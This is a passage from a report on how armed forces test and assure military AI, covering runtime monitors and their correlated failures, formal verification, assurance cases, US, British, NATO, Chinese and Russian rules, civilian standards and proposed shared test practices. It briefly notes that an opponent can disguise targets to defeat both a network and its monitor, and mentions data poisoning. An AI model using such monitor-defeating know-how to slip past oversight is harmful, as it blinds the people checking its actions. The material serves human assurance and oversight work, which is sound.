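In an example with invented numbers, a drone's network makes a hazardous error in 1% of attacks during testing and the monitor catches 90% of those errors, so uncaught errors occur in 0.1% of attacks. The drone is then used at a front where burning vehicles fill the air with smoke and heat. The network's error rate rises to 5%, and the monitor catches only 40% of errors because the same fires interfere with its sensor. Uncaught errors now occur in 5% × 60% = 3% of attacks, thirty times the rate in testing. A staff officer who allowed for the higher error rate but expected the monitor to keep catching 90% of errors would have predicted 0.5%.

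Both components got worse for the same reason, so they were not independent. A monitor is independent of the network if the conditions that cause the network to make errors don't make the monitor more likely to miss them. Components from different suppliers may still not be independent if they share a lens, a power supply or training pictures. An opponent who has captured the drone can also look for a disguise that defeats both the network and the monitor at once.

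To measure the catch rate, testers need errors for the monitor to catch. If a network makes a hazardous error in 1% of attacks, they would need about 2,900 test attacks to get 29 errors, the number suggested earlier for testing Patriot crews. Testers can save time by feeding the monitor false targets, as with those crews, but this covers only the errors they thought of. They also have to repeat the measurement in smoke, snow and any other condition where the army means to rely on the monitor.

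### What a proof about a network can cover

Formal verification proves that a property holds for every input in a stated range, which no number of flights can do. Many neural networks consist of units that pass on a positive number and replace a negative one with zero. Take a tiny network with two such units, and inputs *a* and *b* between 0 and 1:

s = max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a)

An engineer wants to prove that *s* never exceeds 1.5. Each unit can give at most 1, so adding the two maximums gives a limit of 2, which is too high to prove this. But the two units can't both be positive. If *a* is larger, the second unit gives zero, so *s* is at most 1. The reverse holds if *b* is larger. Checking these two cases proves the property for infinitely many inputs.

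Each additional unit can double the number of cases. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified networks designed to help drones avoid collisions. Each network had 300 units and only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. In principle that allows 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits, so their software had to rule out cases in large groups. For most of the networks, they proved that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within set ranges of distance and speed. An image recogniser can have millions of units. Newer tools can verify some large networks, but they usually prove only that tiny changes to a particular picture won't alter its label, much like the certificate described earlier.

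Faster computers would not make it possible to prove that a network recognises tanks, because the proof would need a rule that identifies tanks in pictures. An engineer can define "straight ahead" as a range of angles, but nobody can write such a rule for tanks. If someone could, the drone could use the rule instead of the network.

Engineers can prove more about the ordinary code around the network, such as that no attack command leaves the computer unless the position reading is inside the area, the time limit has not passed and the drone has not already attacked. This proof assumes the position reading is correct, so a spoofed signal could still lead to an attack outside the area. Richard and colleagues recommend the same approach for software agents, because a mission goal in ordinary language is too vague for a proof. Before deployment, engineers would verify the rules on what the agent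 may do, and the software would then only have to check each proposed action against them.

### An assurance case for the drone

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. British defence policy already requires assurance for military AI. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends starting with a claim about the whole system and breaking it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence. It also lists "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false.

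The main claim for the drone might be that over the surveyed farmland, in daylight, on flights of up to forty minutes with one attack each, it attacks a wrong object on at most one flight in 200. With invented evidence, the case could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The drone stays inside the area | A proof of the switching rule, and 60 flights by a pilot who tried to leave | Spoofed satellite navigation |
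| In test conditions, at most one flight in 200 ends in a wrong attack | 598 test flights without one | All the flights used the same six tanks |
| The farmland resembles the test range | Pictures taken over it the day before | Roadworks that brought in pipe lorries |
| The approved software is on board | An automatic check before launch | An update approved without new flights |

The 598 flights are the most expensive evidence in the table, but they support the main claim only if the farmland resembles the range. If a reviewer learns of the roadworks, the army can test the drone on pipe lorries, move the area or cancel the mission. Without the third row, the flights might have seemed sufficient. Richard and colleagues consider this kind of gap the main danger, because the claims and the test results can both look sound when nobody has examined the link between them.

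Quantifying confidence in the whole case is difficult, as the guidebook acknowledges. Suppose a reviewer is 95% sure of each of the four claims. If her doubts are independent, she can be only 81% sure that all four are true. With forty such claims, she could be only 13% sure, so adding claims makes a case weaker unless the evidence for each is very strong.

### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that people whose job is to show a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. In September 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for thirty years,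 and that they treated the safety case as paperwork and missed the danger.

Leveson prefers to start from the accidents that must not happen and work back to the commands that could cause them. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) applied her method to a planned flight test of a neural network on either the X-62A or a Learjet. The resulting plan restricted the flights to daylight and to scenarios engineers had already simulated. It called for testing the monitor with a scripted controller as well as the neural network, and kept a safety pilot ready to take over from both.

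Defenders of assurance cases reply that a written argument gives critics something specific to attack, which a pile of test reports does not. They also see the list of defeaters as a remedy for the bias. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep such cases but make them shorter, and to rename them "risk cases" so that the people writing them would think about what could go wrong. This defence is reasonable, but a manufacturer that writes its own defeaters can choose ones it knows how to answer, just as it can pick a weak red team. An outside reviewer with access to the drone and its test data, and no stake in its approval, would be more likely to find defeaters that are hard to answer. The reviewer could also use Leveson's method to look for them, so an army can combine the two approaches.

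An assurance case also goes out of date. Richard and colleagues propose attaching expiry conditions to uncertain evidence and naming someone responsible for it. The drone's approval might lapse when its makers retrain the network, snow falls on the farmland or the enemy captures a drone intact. A named officer would then have the authority to ground the drones.

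## Existing test rules of armed forces, alliances and standards bodies

Most published rules for military AI require testing but leave officials to decide how good the results must be. The United States has published the most detailed rules, which specify who approves a weapon and who can waive that approval. Britain and NATO have published principles and procedures, while China and Russia have published little beyond statements of policy. Civilian engineers have standards for neural networks and aircraft software that armed forces could borrow from.

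### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets an operator has selected. Tests must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will work as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The weapon must also finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop the attack or get instructions from the operator.

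This is more demanding than the December 2025 draft in Geneva, which did not mention opponents who try to make the system fail. The directive also defines failure broadly, to include jamming, decoys, human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, and unanticipated situations. Under that definition, the Patriot crews' misplaced trust in their computer would count as part of a system failure rather than as a separate support issue.

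The US armed services test their own weapons. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees developmental tests. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, oversees operational tests, approves the test plans of major programmes and judges whether the weapons on its list have met the standard. If engineers later change a weapon, they must test it again to make sure critical safety features still work.

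The retesting rule fits ordinary software better than learned models. Under the rule, testers look for new "operating states" and for changes in how the system moves between states. The drone described earlier has states such as searching, tracking and attacking. Retraining its network adds no new state, but it can change which vehicles make the drone switch from tracking to attacking. The rule also mentions "other relevant changes", so testers can justify flying the drone again, but they have no guidance on how many flights would be enough.

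The directive contains no pass mark, although it makes the under secretary responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". It calls for "concrete, testable requirements" for all the parts of a weapon that do not use AI, but for the AI it calls only for testable requirements that put the department's ethical principles into practice. Tests must show that the AI is robust "according to design requirements", which each programme writes for itself. A programme whose requirements mentioned only clear daylight could satisfy that clause without test flights in dust, although the general demand for realistic tests ought to prevent this.

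Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must do so again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. Before fielding, the officials must verify that the tests were realistic and proportionate to the harm a wrong attack could do. A more dangerous weapon therefore needs stronger evidence, but the officials decide how much stronger. The head of DOT&E has no vote, though his office is represented on the working group that advises them.

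The directive also requires a new senior review of a modified weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. The talks in Geneva left open when a modification requires a new review. Under the directive, officials would still have to decide whether retraining a network on pictures of new camouflage is a substantial change.

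### Weapons that skip the senior review

Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review, and neither do non-lethal weapons that act on objects by non-physical means, such as jammers. Weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, provided that they target objects and an operator can intervene. All exempt weapons must still go through the tests. Patriot would probably qualify for the defensive exemption, so the kind of system behind the 2003 shootings might not need a senior review today. Armies have used such defensive weapons for decades and need them to react within seconds, which is a fair reason to treat them differently. But experience with Patriot shows that an operator who can intervene may not do so.

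The directive may not cover planning software at a headquarters, because it excludes systems that are not weapon systems. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions. The choice affects testing because the requirement for trials against an adaptive adversary applies only to what the Pentagon defines as a weapon system.

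When military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews but not the testing rules. In those reviews, officials from outside the programme compare the test results with the harm a mistake could do, so a waiver leaves fewer people to notice if the tests fell short. Congress has enacted a section on notification of these waivers, listed in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

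The public knows little about how the reviews work in practice. A Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Without published decisions, "sufficient confidence" could mean 300 flights or 30,000. If the Pentagon published even a few redacted decisions, engineers could infer roughly how much evidence officials expect.

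### The 2025 guidebook and the 2026 memorandum

The Department of Defense guidebook of September 2025 recommends runtime monitors, assurance cases and red teams but does not require anyone to use them. It does not cover decision aids that do not physically act. According to the guidebook, requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad, too narrow, inconsistent or impossible to test, so testers can receive a weapon with nothing definite to check. It recommends that testers help write the requirements, but acknowledges that they have often played a minimal role in doing so.

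The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, tells national security agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. Its "assurance" pillar also requires agencies to test their AI and ensure that its designers make it reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines robustness as maintaining "a level of performance" in varied circumstances, including conditions the system was not meant for. The definition does not specify the level, so a recogniser whose accuracy drops from 98% to 30% in snow could still meet it. Testers would also have to run a system outside its operating envelope to check its robustness, which the directive's clause on design requirements does not clearly require.

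The memorandum also requires agencies to prevent companies from disabling or materially modifying an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would stop a supplier from quietly replacing a language model after the army had tested it, but only if officials treat a new version as a material change.

The Pentagon had 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, and must then review it every year. CSIS points out that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. The January 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. Standard test methods for national security AI were due on 3 October 2026, but the memorandum allows classified versions and requires publication only "where appropriate". The memorandum also calls for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

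A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rushed update. He warned that if a weapon killed civilians or allied soldiers, the host country could close its bases or airspace to US forces. An adversary would then have a reason to cause such an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded system. This argument is stronger than a general plea for caution because the adversary would need only one serious mistake in the right host country. The letter gives no example of an adversary trying this, and Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed the possibility.

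Congress may also write parts of the directive into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer rewrite them. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a Senate defence bill, also covered in Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, would do this for some of the testing protocols for fully autonomous weapons. The bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress.

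### Fewer testers and faster fielding

Congress created DOT&E in 1983 so that somebody other than the services would judge the weapons they wanted to buy. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46: 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. In his memorandum, he called some of its functions redundant and expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. The services run their own trials, so some duplication is likely, but an independent check is partly meant to duplicate their work. The office still has the same tasks under the directive, from setting standards for operational tests to deciding what data to collect after fielding. Nobody has published a comparison of the faults it caught before and after the cuts, so their effect is hard to judge.

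The Pentagon has since made its fullest case for speed in a memorandum on counter-drone weapons, which Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a weapon. If tests indicate a low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim approvals while the longer paperwork continues. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes the aim as reforming historically lengthy approval processes.

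Delaying a weapon for more testing can lead to deaths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drones kill two soldiers a month at a base and that a new gun would halve the losses. Six more months of testing would mean six more deaths. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance that the gun has a fault that would make it shoot down a friendly helicopter carrying ten people during those six months, and that the tests would find the fault. Fielding the gun immediately would cause two extra deaths on average, compared with six from waiting, so it is the better choice. Waiting is better if the chance of the fault is above 60%. Nobody can estimate that chance well without some testing, but a week of trials with friendly helicopters might narrow it down enough to decide.

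The memorandum also tells officials to reuse test results and approvals from other parts of the government when commanders face the same threat. This saves time, but the results may not apply if conditions differ. For example, if the gun used a learned model to tell drones from birds and passed its tests in a desert, it might still mistake gulls for drones at a naval base that faces the same threat. The services can repeat a safety review if a material change creates new risk, so an official who thought of the gulls could ask for one. But anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a task force, which gives officials a reason to approve doubtful cases.

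Project Agincourt, which Hegseth announced two days later, is meant to produce a new military command for drones and robots. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, promised that competitions, exercises and combat performance would decide which systems the Pentagon buys in large numbers, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. They also wrote that nobody would declare the new systems ready on the basis of paperwork. This is sensible, because a combat unit will find problems that a test range cannot reproduce.

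Competitions can mislead, though, if each system gets only a few trials. Suppose 20 companies enter drones that all hit the right target 70% of the time, and each drone flies ten trials. The chance that a given drone scores ten out of ten is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.7¹⁰)²⁰ ≈ 44%

The judges would then have a winner that has a perfect record but is no better than the other 19. They could avoid this mistake by having the winner fly new trials and counting only those. Combat performance is a weak measure because, as described earlier, units may never learn what a drone hit.

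The new command may also test the weapons it wants to use. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* identifies one office for developmental tests and a joint task force for operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate committee's bill would give a similar command its own operational test authority. Testers who work beside the users learn quickly what soldiers need, but their commander will want the weapons to pass. DOT&E could check their work if it had enough staff. According to Vincent's (2026) *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, the command is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027.

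### Britain and NATO

The British Ministry of Defence published the first part of its rules, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. (A JSP, or joint service publication, contains policy for all the armed forces.) JSP 936 applies to AI throughout defence, including the planning software that the American weapons directive may not cover. Senior officers for responsible AI oversee AI work in each major defence organisation, and riskier projects need approval from higher up in the ministry.

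The ministry's 2022 ethical principles require AI systems to perform as expected "within acceptable performance parameters" and to be checked again when they learn or move to a new setting. Neither the principles nor JSP 936 sets those parameters. A single pass mark would hardly work for rules that cover both loitering weapons and software for ordering spare parts. The British approach therefore depends more than the American one on the people who apply it to each project.

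NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in October 2021. Its reliability principle closely follows the one that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2020. Both call for well-defined uses and for testing within those uses over the system's whole life. In the American version, the testing covers "safety, security, and effectiveness"; NATO replaced "effectiveness" with "robustness". Even with NATO's stricter-sounding wording, testers who stay within the defined uses will learn little about how a system behaves outside them.

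In February 2023 NATO's Data and AI Review Board began work on a certification standard to help companies and institutions show that their AI followed the principles. The board planned to finish by the end of that year but had not published a standard by then, and whether it completed one for internal use is not publicly known. NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 set the looser aim of an alliance-wide "landscape" for testing.

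Certification is difficult for NATO because its members buy most of the weapons and have their own approval procedures. Still, the alliance has agreed on technical standards before, including airworthiness rules for military drones that use crash rates per flight hour. Engineers can estimate those rates from the known failure rates of motors, batteries and control surfaces, but no such records exist for a new neural network's choice of targets.

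### China and Russia

China's public texts describe the qualities it wants but not how to test for them. Its 2021 position paper on military AI urged states to make the technology safer, more reliable and more controllable, and to restrict the military use of immature AI. A 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks described acceptable autonomous weapons as reliable and under human control. It described unacceptable ones as lethal, working without human intervention, impossible to stop, indiscriminate in killing, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any weapons would be unacceptable if the definition required all five characteristics.

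China also has general rules for testing military equipment, which took effect in February 2022. State media described performance trials followed by combat trials and assessment in service, much like the stages American testers use. Their summaries gave no test method or pass mark for machine-learning models. China's national military standards (GJB) are often restricted, so one for target recognisers could exist without outsiders knowing.

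Russia has told other states about a 2022 defence ministry policy on weapons that use AI. In papers for the UN talks, it listed testing in realistic conditions among the ways for people to keep control of autonomous weapons, along with greater reliability and limits on targets, time and area. In Geneva in 2026, however, it wanted to confine the testing clause to "expected" environments. Russia has published civilian standards on trust in AI systems, but it restricts access to many of its military standards.

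Because of these gaps, other states cannot check China's and Russia's claims. But the gaps do not show that the two countries test their weapons poorly, since an army has practical reasons to test weapons that its own soldiers will stand beside, whatever it publishes. Some of the American test methods due in October 2026 may also be secret.

### What civilian standards could lend

ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies for technology, have a joint series on the robustness of neural networks called ISO/IEC 24029. The overview of 2021 describes a procedure in which testers state a robustness goal, plan the tests, run them and interpret the results. It groups the methods into statistical tests, formal proofs and trials by experts or users. The second part, from 2023, covers formal proofs and describes four properties that engineers can try to establish:

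| Property | Question | Example for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Does the answer stay the same over a range of inputs? | Does the label survive a 10% change in brightness? |
| Sensitivity | How much does the output vary over that range? | Can the score move by more than 0.05? |
| Relevance | Which inputs affect the output most? | Does the hull or the mud behind it decide the label? |
| Reachability | Can the system get into a given state? | Can a series of decisions take the drone outside its area? |

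An army could use this to replace "the drone is robust" with a checkable claim, such as stability under a 10% change in brightness. The series does not set the 10% figure. Like the certificate described earlier, it works best for changes that can be described mathematically.

Aviation regulators classify each possible failure by its consequences, and software whose failure could destroy an airliner goes through much stricter checks than software for the cabin lights. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aerospace standards in the United States and Europe, have been extending this approach to machine learning in a joint document, ARP6983/ED-324. It covers the data used to develop a model as well as the code. Developers who follow it also define the conditions in which the model will operate.

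Armed forces could adopt, almost unchanged, the rule that more dangerous systems need stricter checks, with the strictest for a network that chooses targets. They could also copy the civilian separation of roles, since an aviation regulator neither builds nor buys the aircraft. The standard will help less against enemies, because civil aircraft have to withstand sabotage and hacking but not surroundings designed to fool them. The joint work also concentrates on models that stop learning before they enter service, so it offers little for networks that an army retrains during a war.

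NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline from the US standards agency, is even more general. It says that the field is changing too fast for a standard to specify technical details, and that evaluators will often have to settle for probabilities. Its most useful contribution is to distinguish "testing", a strictly specified and repeatable measurement, from "evaluation", any documented judgement against stated criteria. A red team that changes its attack after each failure would fit the definition of evaluation better. A manufacturer could therefore meet a military rule that required only "testing" in this sense by running the same ten scripted attacks every year.

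NIST also notes that a model's developer often does not know how customers will use it, while users, who know the setting, lack the developer's knowledge of the model. Secrecy makes this worse in defence, because an army may be unable to tell a supplier where it plans to fight, and the supplier may refuse to share its training data. A military standard could require each side to disclose enough for someone with a security clearance to combine their knowledge of the model and the setting.

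The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets the most explicit legal duty. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to keep it throughout their lives. It names data poisoning and adversarial inputs among the attacks that developers must address where appropriate. But Article 2 excludes systems made or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells the same recognition system to a border agency and an army may have to meet the duty only for the border agency.

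The Act does not set an accuracy figure either, but it requires the maker to state the system's accuracy, and the method used to measure it, in the instructions for use. An army could demand the same from its suppliers without first agreeing on a pass mark. The drone's maker would have to state the error rate in dusty conditions, and the army could compare that rate with its own trial results.

### Why so few rules contain a number

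| Document | Who tests or arranges tests | Conditions | Pass mark | Who decides or can waive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense directive | The armed services, with Pentagon oversight | Realistic, against adaptive adversaries | None | Three senior officials; the deputy secretary can waive their review |
| Department of Defense guidebook | Advice for government test teams | The system's missions and surroundings | None | Nobody, as it is not binding |
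| White House memorandum | Each national security agency | Robustness includes unintended conditions | None | Agency heads; no waiver stated for testing |
| JSP 936 | Project teams | The intended use, with new checks in new settings | None | Higher officials for riskier projects |
| NATO principle | Members and NATO bodies | Well-defined uses | None | National or NATO certifiers |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | The maker | Errors, faults and attacks | "Appropriate", with accuracy declared | Not applicable to purely military systems |

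One reason is that a failure rate depends on what the failures are counted against. Patriot's two wrongful shootings in 2003 were 18% of its engagements but one for every 20,500 friendly sorties. Under a limit of 1%, the system would have failed by the first measure and passed easily by the second. The right measure differs between an air-defence battery, which watches thousands of friendly aircraft, and a drone that attacks once and destroys itself.

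Low limits are also very hard to verify. The directive refers designers to MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's safety standard, whose example scale defines an "improbable" mishap as one with less than a one-in-a-million chance of happening during the life of an item. By the rule of three, testers would need to run three million items through their whole lives without a mishap to support that figure.

For software, the standard largely avoids probabilities because the chance that a single software function will fail is difficult to determine and cannot be estimated from past data. Instead, it ranks each function by how much control the software has and how much harm a failure could do, and requires more analysis and testing for the higher ranks. Civil aviation takes a similar approach. Regulators set a failure rate for the aircraft's systems, but the main standard for aircraft software states that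 following its strictest procedures does not imply any particular failure rate. Engineers in both fields adopted rules about process because they had no credible way to measure how often software would fail, and learned models have made this harder to measure.

Governments also have political and military reasons to keep test figures secret. A minister who published an acceptable rate of wrongful attacks would be stating how many civilians the army was prepared to hit by mistake. An enemy that learned a drone had passed at 95% in daylight and 60% in smoke would use smoke against it. These reasons don't justify having no figure at all, because an inspector with a security clearance could still check a secret one.

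Armed forces routinely write numerical requirements for individual weapons, and under the directive the chairman of the Joint Chiefs is to assess the performance targets for autonomous ones. Figures belong in these requirements more than in a general policy, because the people who write a weapon's requirements know what it is for. But a programme that chooses its own figure can also lower it when the trials go badly, and the change would not appear in the public rules.

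## Proposals for test practices shared between states

Governments could agree on how to test military AI even if they keep their pass marks secret. They might agree, for instance, to retest a weapon before sending it to a new climate, or to withdraw it from use after it kills the wrong people. Retired officials, diplomats and test engineers have proposed many such practices, mostly outside the treaty talks in Geneva. None of these proposals creates a legal duty to test military AI.

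### An unofficial text by American, Chinese and other experts

The most detailed proposal is a list of 22 practices that a group of experts completed in December 2024. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), a summary from a Washington think tank, describes the group as American, Indian, European and Chinese. They met in a "Track 2" dialogue, meaning unofficial talks between academics, former officials and other private citizens. Russians had attended earlier meetings. The experts spent nearly two years drafting the list to find out whether people from rival countries could agree at all on how to test weapons with significant AI components.

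DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes what appears to be the same series of talks. AI became a topic in about 2018. According to a former American official who took part, the Chinese side at first preferred general principles, so the group played out scenarios to show that principles were not enough. In one, a fictional country's weapon killed another country's pilot because of an algorithmic error. The players realised that nobody would believe it was an accident.

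The participants then spent some time on definitions. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, said the two sides had been talking past each other about autonomous weapons until they put their definitions in writing. One side might say "system" where the other said "platform". They turned next to testing. Before the May 2024 meeting in Thailand, the American team discussed its plans with Pentagon officials. DefenseScoop interviewed only Americans for this account. They gave themselves most of the credit for the move from principles to details, and Chinese participants might remember it differently.

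### What the practices ask for

*AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* covers test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Ten practices concern design and development, five deployment, and seven standards, incidents and openness.

During development, testers should use data from conditions as close as possible to those expected in use. If an enemy prevents them from collecting such data, they may add synthetic data, and they should record where all the data came from and who has handled it. For the drone described earlier, that record would help to trace a poisoned picture. Another proposed practice is to test unusual cases in "harsh, uncertain, and dynamic" environments. The experts therefore wanted tests beyond the expected conditions, an idea Russia resisted in Geneva.

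Test plans should also specify how much testers will rely on simulation and how they will validate the simulation, especially if enemies are likely to deceive the system. Another proposed practice is to test whether operators can supervise the system under operational conditions. The US Army did not test this for Patriot crews but assumed they could. For weapons and critical decision aids that use language models, testers must specify "negligible limits" on errors and check that the system stays within them.

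Under the retesting rule, which goes further than most official rules, armies should test a system again before every move to a different operational environment, even if its software has not changed. The new tests may be narrower than the first ones. For example, the counter-drone gun that passed its tests in a desert would have to be tested around gulls before it went to a naval base. The Pentagon's counter-drone memorandum discourages such retesting.

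Before deployment, red teams should challenge the reasoning behind the system's design as well as attack the system itself. Plans should list possible catastrophic errors, above all in strategic command and control, and explain how the army would detect and correct them. Systems that continue to learn in the field need special care because they may start to behave in ways that nobody has tested and may give hackers another way to compromise them.

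The most unusual proposals concern incidents. Governments would agree on which accidents require an investigation, whether foreigners may take part, what secret information they may see, and how much to publish afterwards. The former official told DefenseScoop that China and the United States were unlikely to let each other lead an inquiry into their armed forces. The official hoped instead that each would follow a standard at home and keep the weapon out of service until engineers had fixed the fault. Such a standard would be useful even without foreign inspectors. After the Patriot shootings, for example, it could have required the US Army to publish which faults it had and had not fixed.

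States should also publish some of their methods, such as the criteria that determine how rigorous a test must be. An army could do this without revealing any results. Finally, the text recommends the precautionary principle, which it defines as "caution, pause, and review" when the effects of something new are disputed or unknown. As with the counter-drone gun, a pause can lead to deaths, and the text has no method for comparing this risk with the risk of going ahead.

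### What they leave out

The practices contain no pass marks, although the participants had discussed them. In one meeting, a Chinese official reportedly suggested a safety level of 75%. When the Americans asked whether he could accept a 25% risk of an accident, he replied that the result might be "one dead American". The former official who described the exchange thought the Chinese official may have been joking.

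By the formula for trials without a failure, testers need 11 failure-free flights to support a failure rate of at most 25%, and 299 to support a rate of at most 1%. An army that flew 11 times and one that flew 299 times could both truthfully claim to follow the practices. "Negligible limits" on a language model's errors would not create a common standard either, because each army decides for itself what is negligible.

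The text also does not require testers to be independent of the developer, or red teams to have any particular skill or access. It covers how a new component works with an army's own equipment, but not how two opposing armies' agents might interact, which neither side can test alone. It has no rule for waivers in wartime, when commanders are most likely to want them. It leaves governments to consider whether any of the practices should become binding and how to enforce them.

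No government appears to have adopted the practices. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook recommends many of them, including continual testing and red teams, but this is weak evidence of influence because engineers already favoured them. The experts' agreement suggests that Chinese and American specialists do not disagree much about what a sound test programme contains. It is weaker evidence of their governments' views, since participants in such talks tend to favour cooperation and can sign without a ministry's approval.

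### Declarations that states can sign

Governments have signed shorter and vaguer texts. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. States that endorse it should appropriately and rigorously test the safety, security and effectiveness of their military AI, within well-defined uses and throughout each system's life. If a system continues to learn, they should monitor it to check that critical safety features still work. The wording closely follows the Pentagon's 2020 principle, so the United States promised little beyond what it already required of itself.

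By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, including the United States but not China or Russia. Endorsing states had met in Maryland that March and formed working groups, including one on assurance. The US administration that organised this work left office in January 2025, and it is unclear how much the declaration still matters to the US government. The declaration is not legally binding, so a government can ignore it without withdrawing.

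The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. Each summit produced a voluntary text:

| Summit | Text | Signed | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Israel, which attended; Russia, which was not invited |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 states, including the United States | China |
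| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of the 85 states attending | The United States and China |

The Seoul text committed its signatories to discuss several measures further, including rigorous protocols for test and evaluation. This is weaker than the declaration's commitment to test, but it treats testing as something states might work out together. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI*, started from the Seoul text and argued that testers should treat the human user as part of the system. GC REAIM, the expert commission that the Dutch government set up at the first summit, published its own guidance in *Responsible by Design* (2025).

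At A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits on military AI but did not want to limit themselves more than their adversaries did. The dilemma may explain why states are reluctant to accept limits on weapons, but it applies less well to testing, because an army that skips its tests may harm itself.

An example with invented numbers shows when testing fits the dilemma. Suppose two rival armies each value a tested weapon at 10 points. If only one army skips the tests, it gains 3 points by fielding its weapon sooner, and its rival loses 3. Any army that skips the tests also loses *c* points because its untested weapon fails more often.

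| | Rival tests | Rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Army tests | 10 | 7 |
| Army skips the tests | 13 − c | 10 − c |

If *c* is 5, because the weapon often hits the army's own troops, testing is better whatever the rival does. If *c* is 2, an army always gains a point by skipping the tests. The two armies then face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both skip the tests and end up with 8 points each, although both would have had 10 if they had tested.

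The value of *c* includes only losses that the army itself cares about. Even without an agreement, an army will do more tests on a drone that crashes on its own launch crew, but it may not do so for a drone that mistakes foreign school buses for tanks. Shared rules would therefore help most with errors that harm civilians, neutral countries or a rival with whom the army is not yet at war. Under the declaration and the REAIM texts, each government decides which errors to look for.

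### The General Assembly

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain, which the Netherlands and South Korea proposed. The vote was 159 to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views but set no test requirements. A second resolution a year later led to three days of informal talks in Geneva. These covered all military AI, including planning software, which falls outside the CCW talks on autonomous weapons.

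The talks took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, think the talks could develop into a permanent forum that brings together today's scattered initiatives, but expect this to be difficult because the great powers are reluctant to make rules jointly. A forum open to every state would at least include those that had no say in the wording of the American declaration.

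An agreement on shared test practices would include many states that cannot properly test military AI themselves. At the June meeting, Argüello's *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI* (2026) described risks that no state can manage alone, because they may arise from interactions among systems, suppliers, doctrines and crises. A small country that buys a drone from abroad may have neither a test range nor anyone who can judge the maker's figures. If it signs a promise of rigorous testing, it will have to rely on the maker or a friendly army to do the testing.

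### Testing as reassurance

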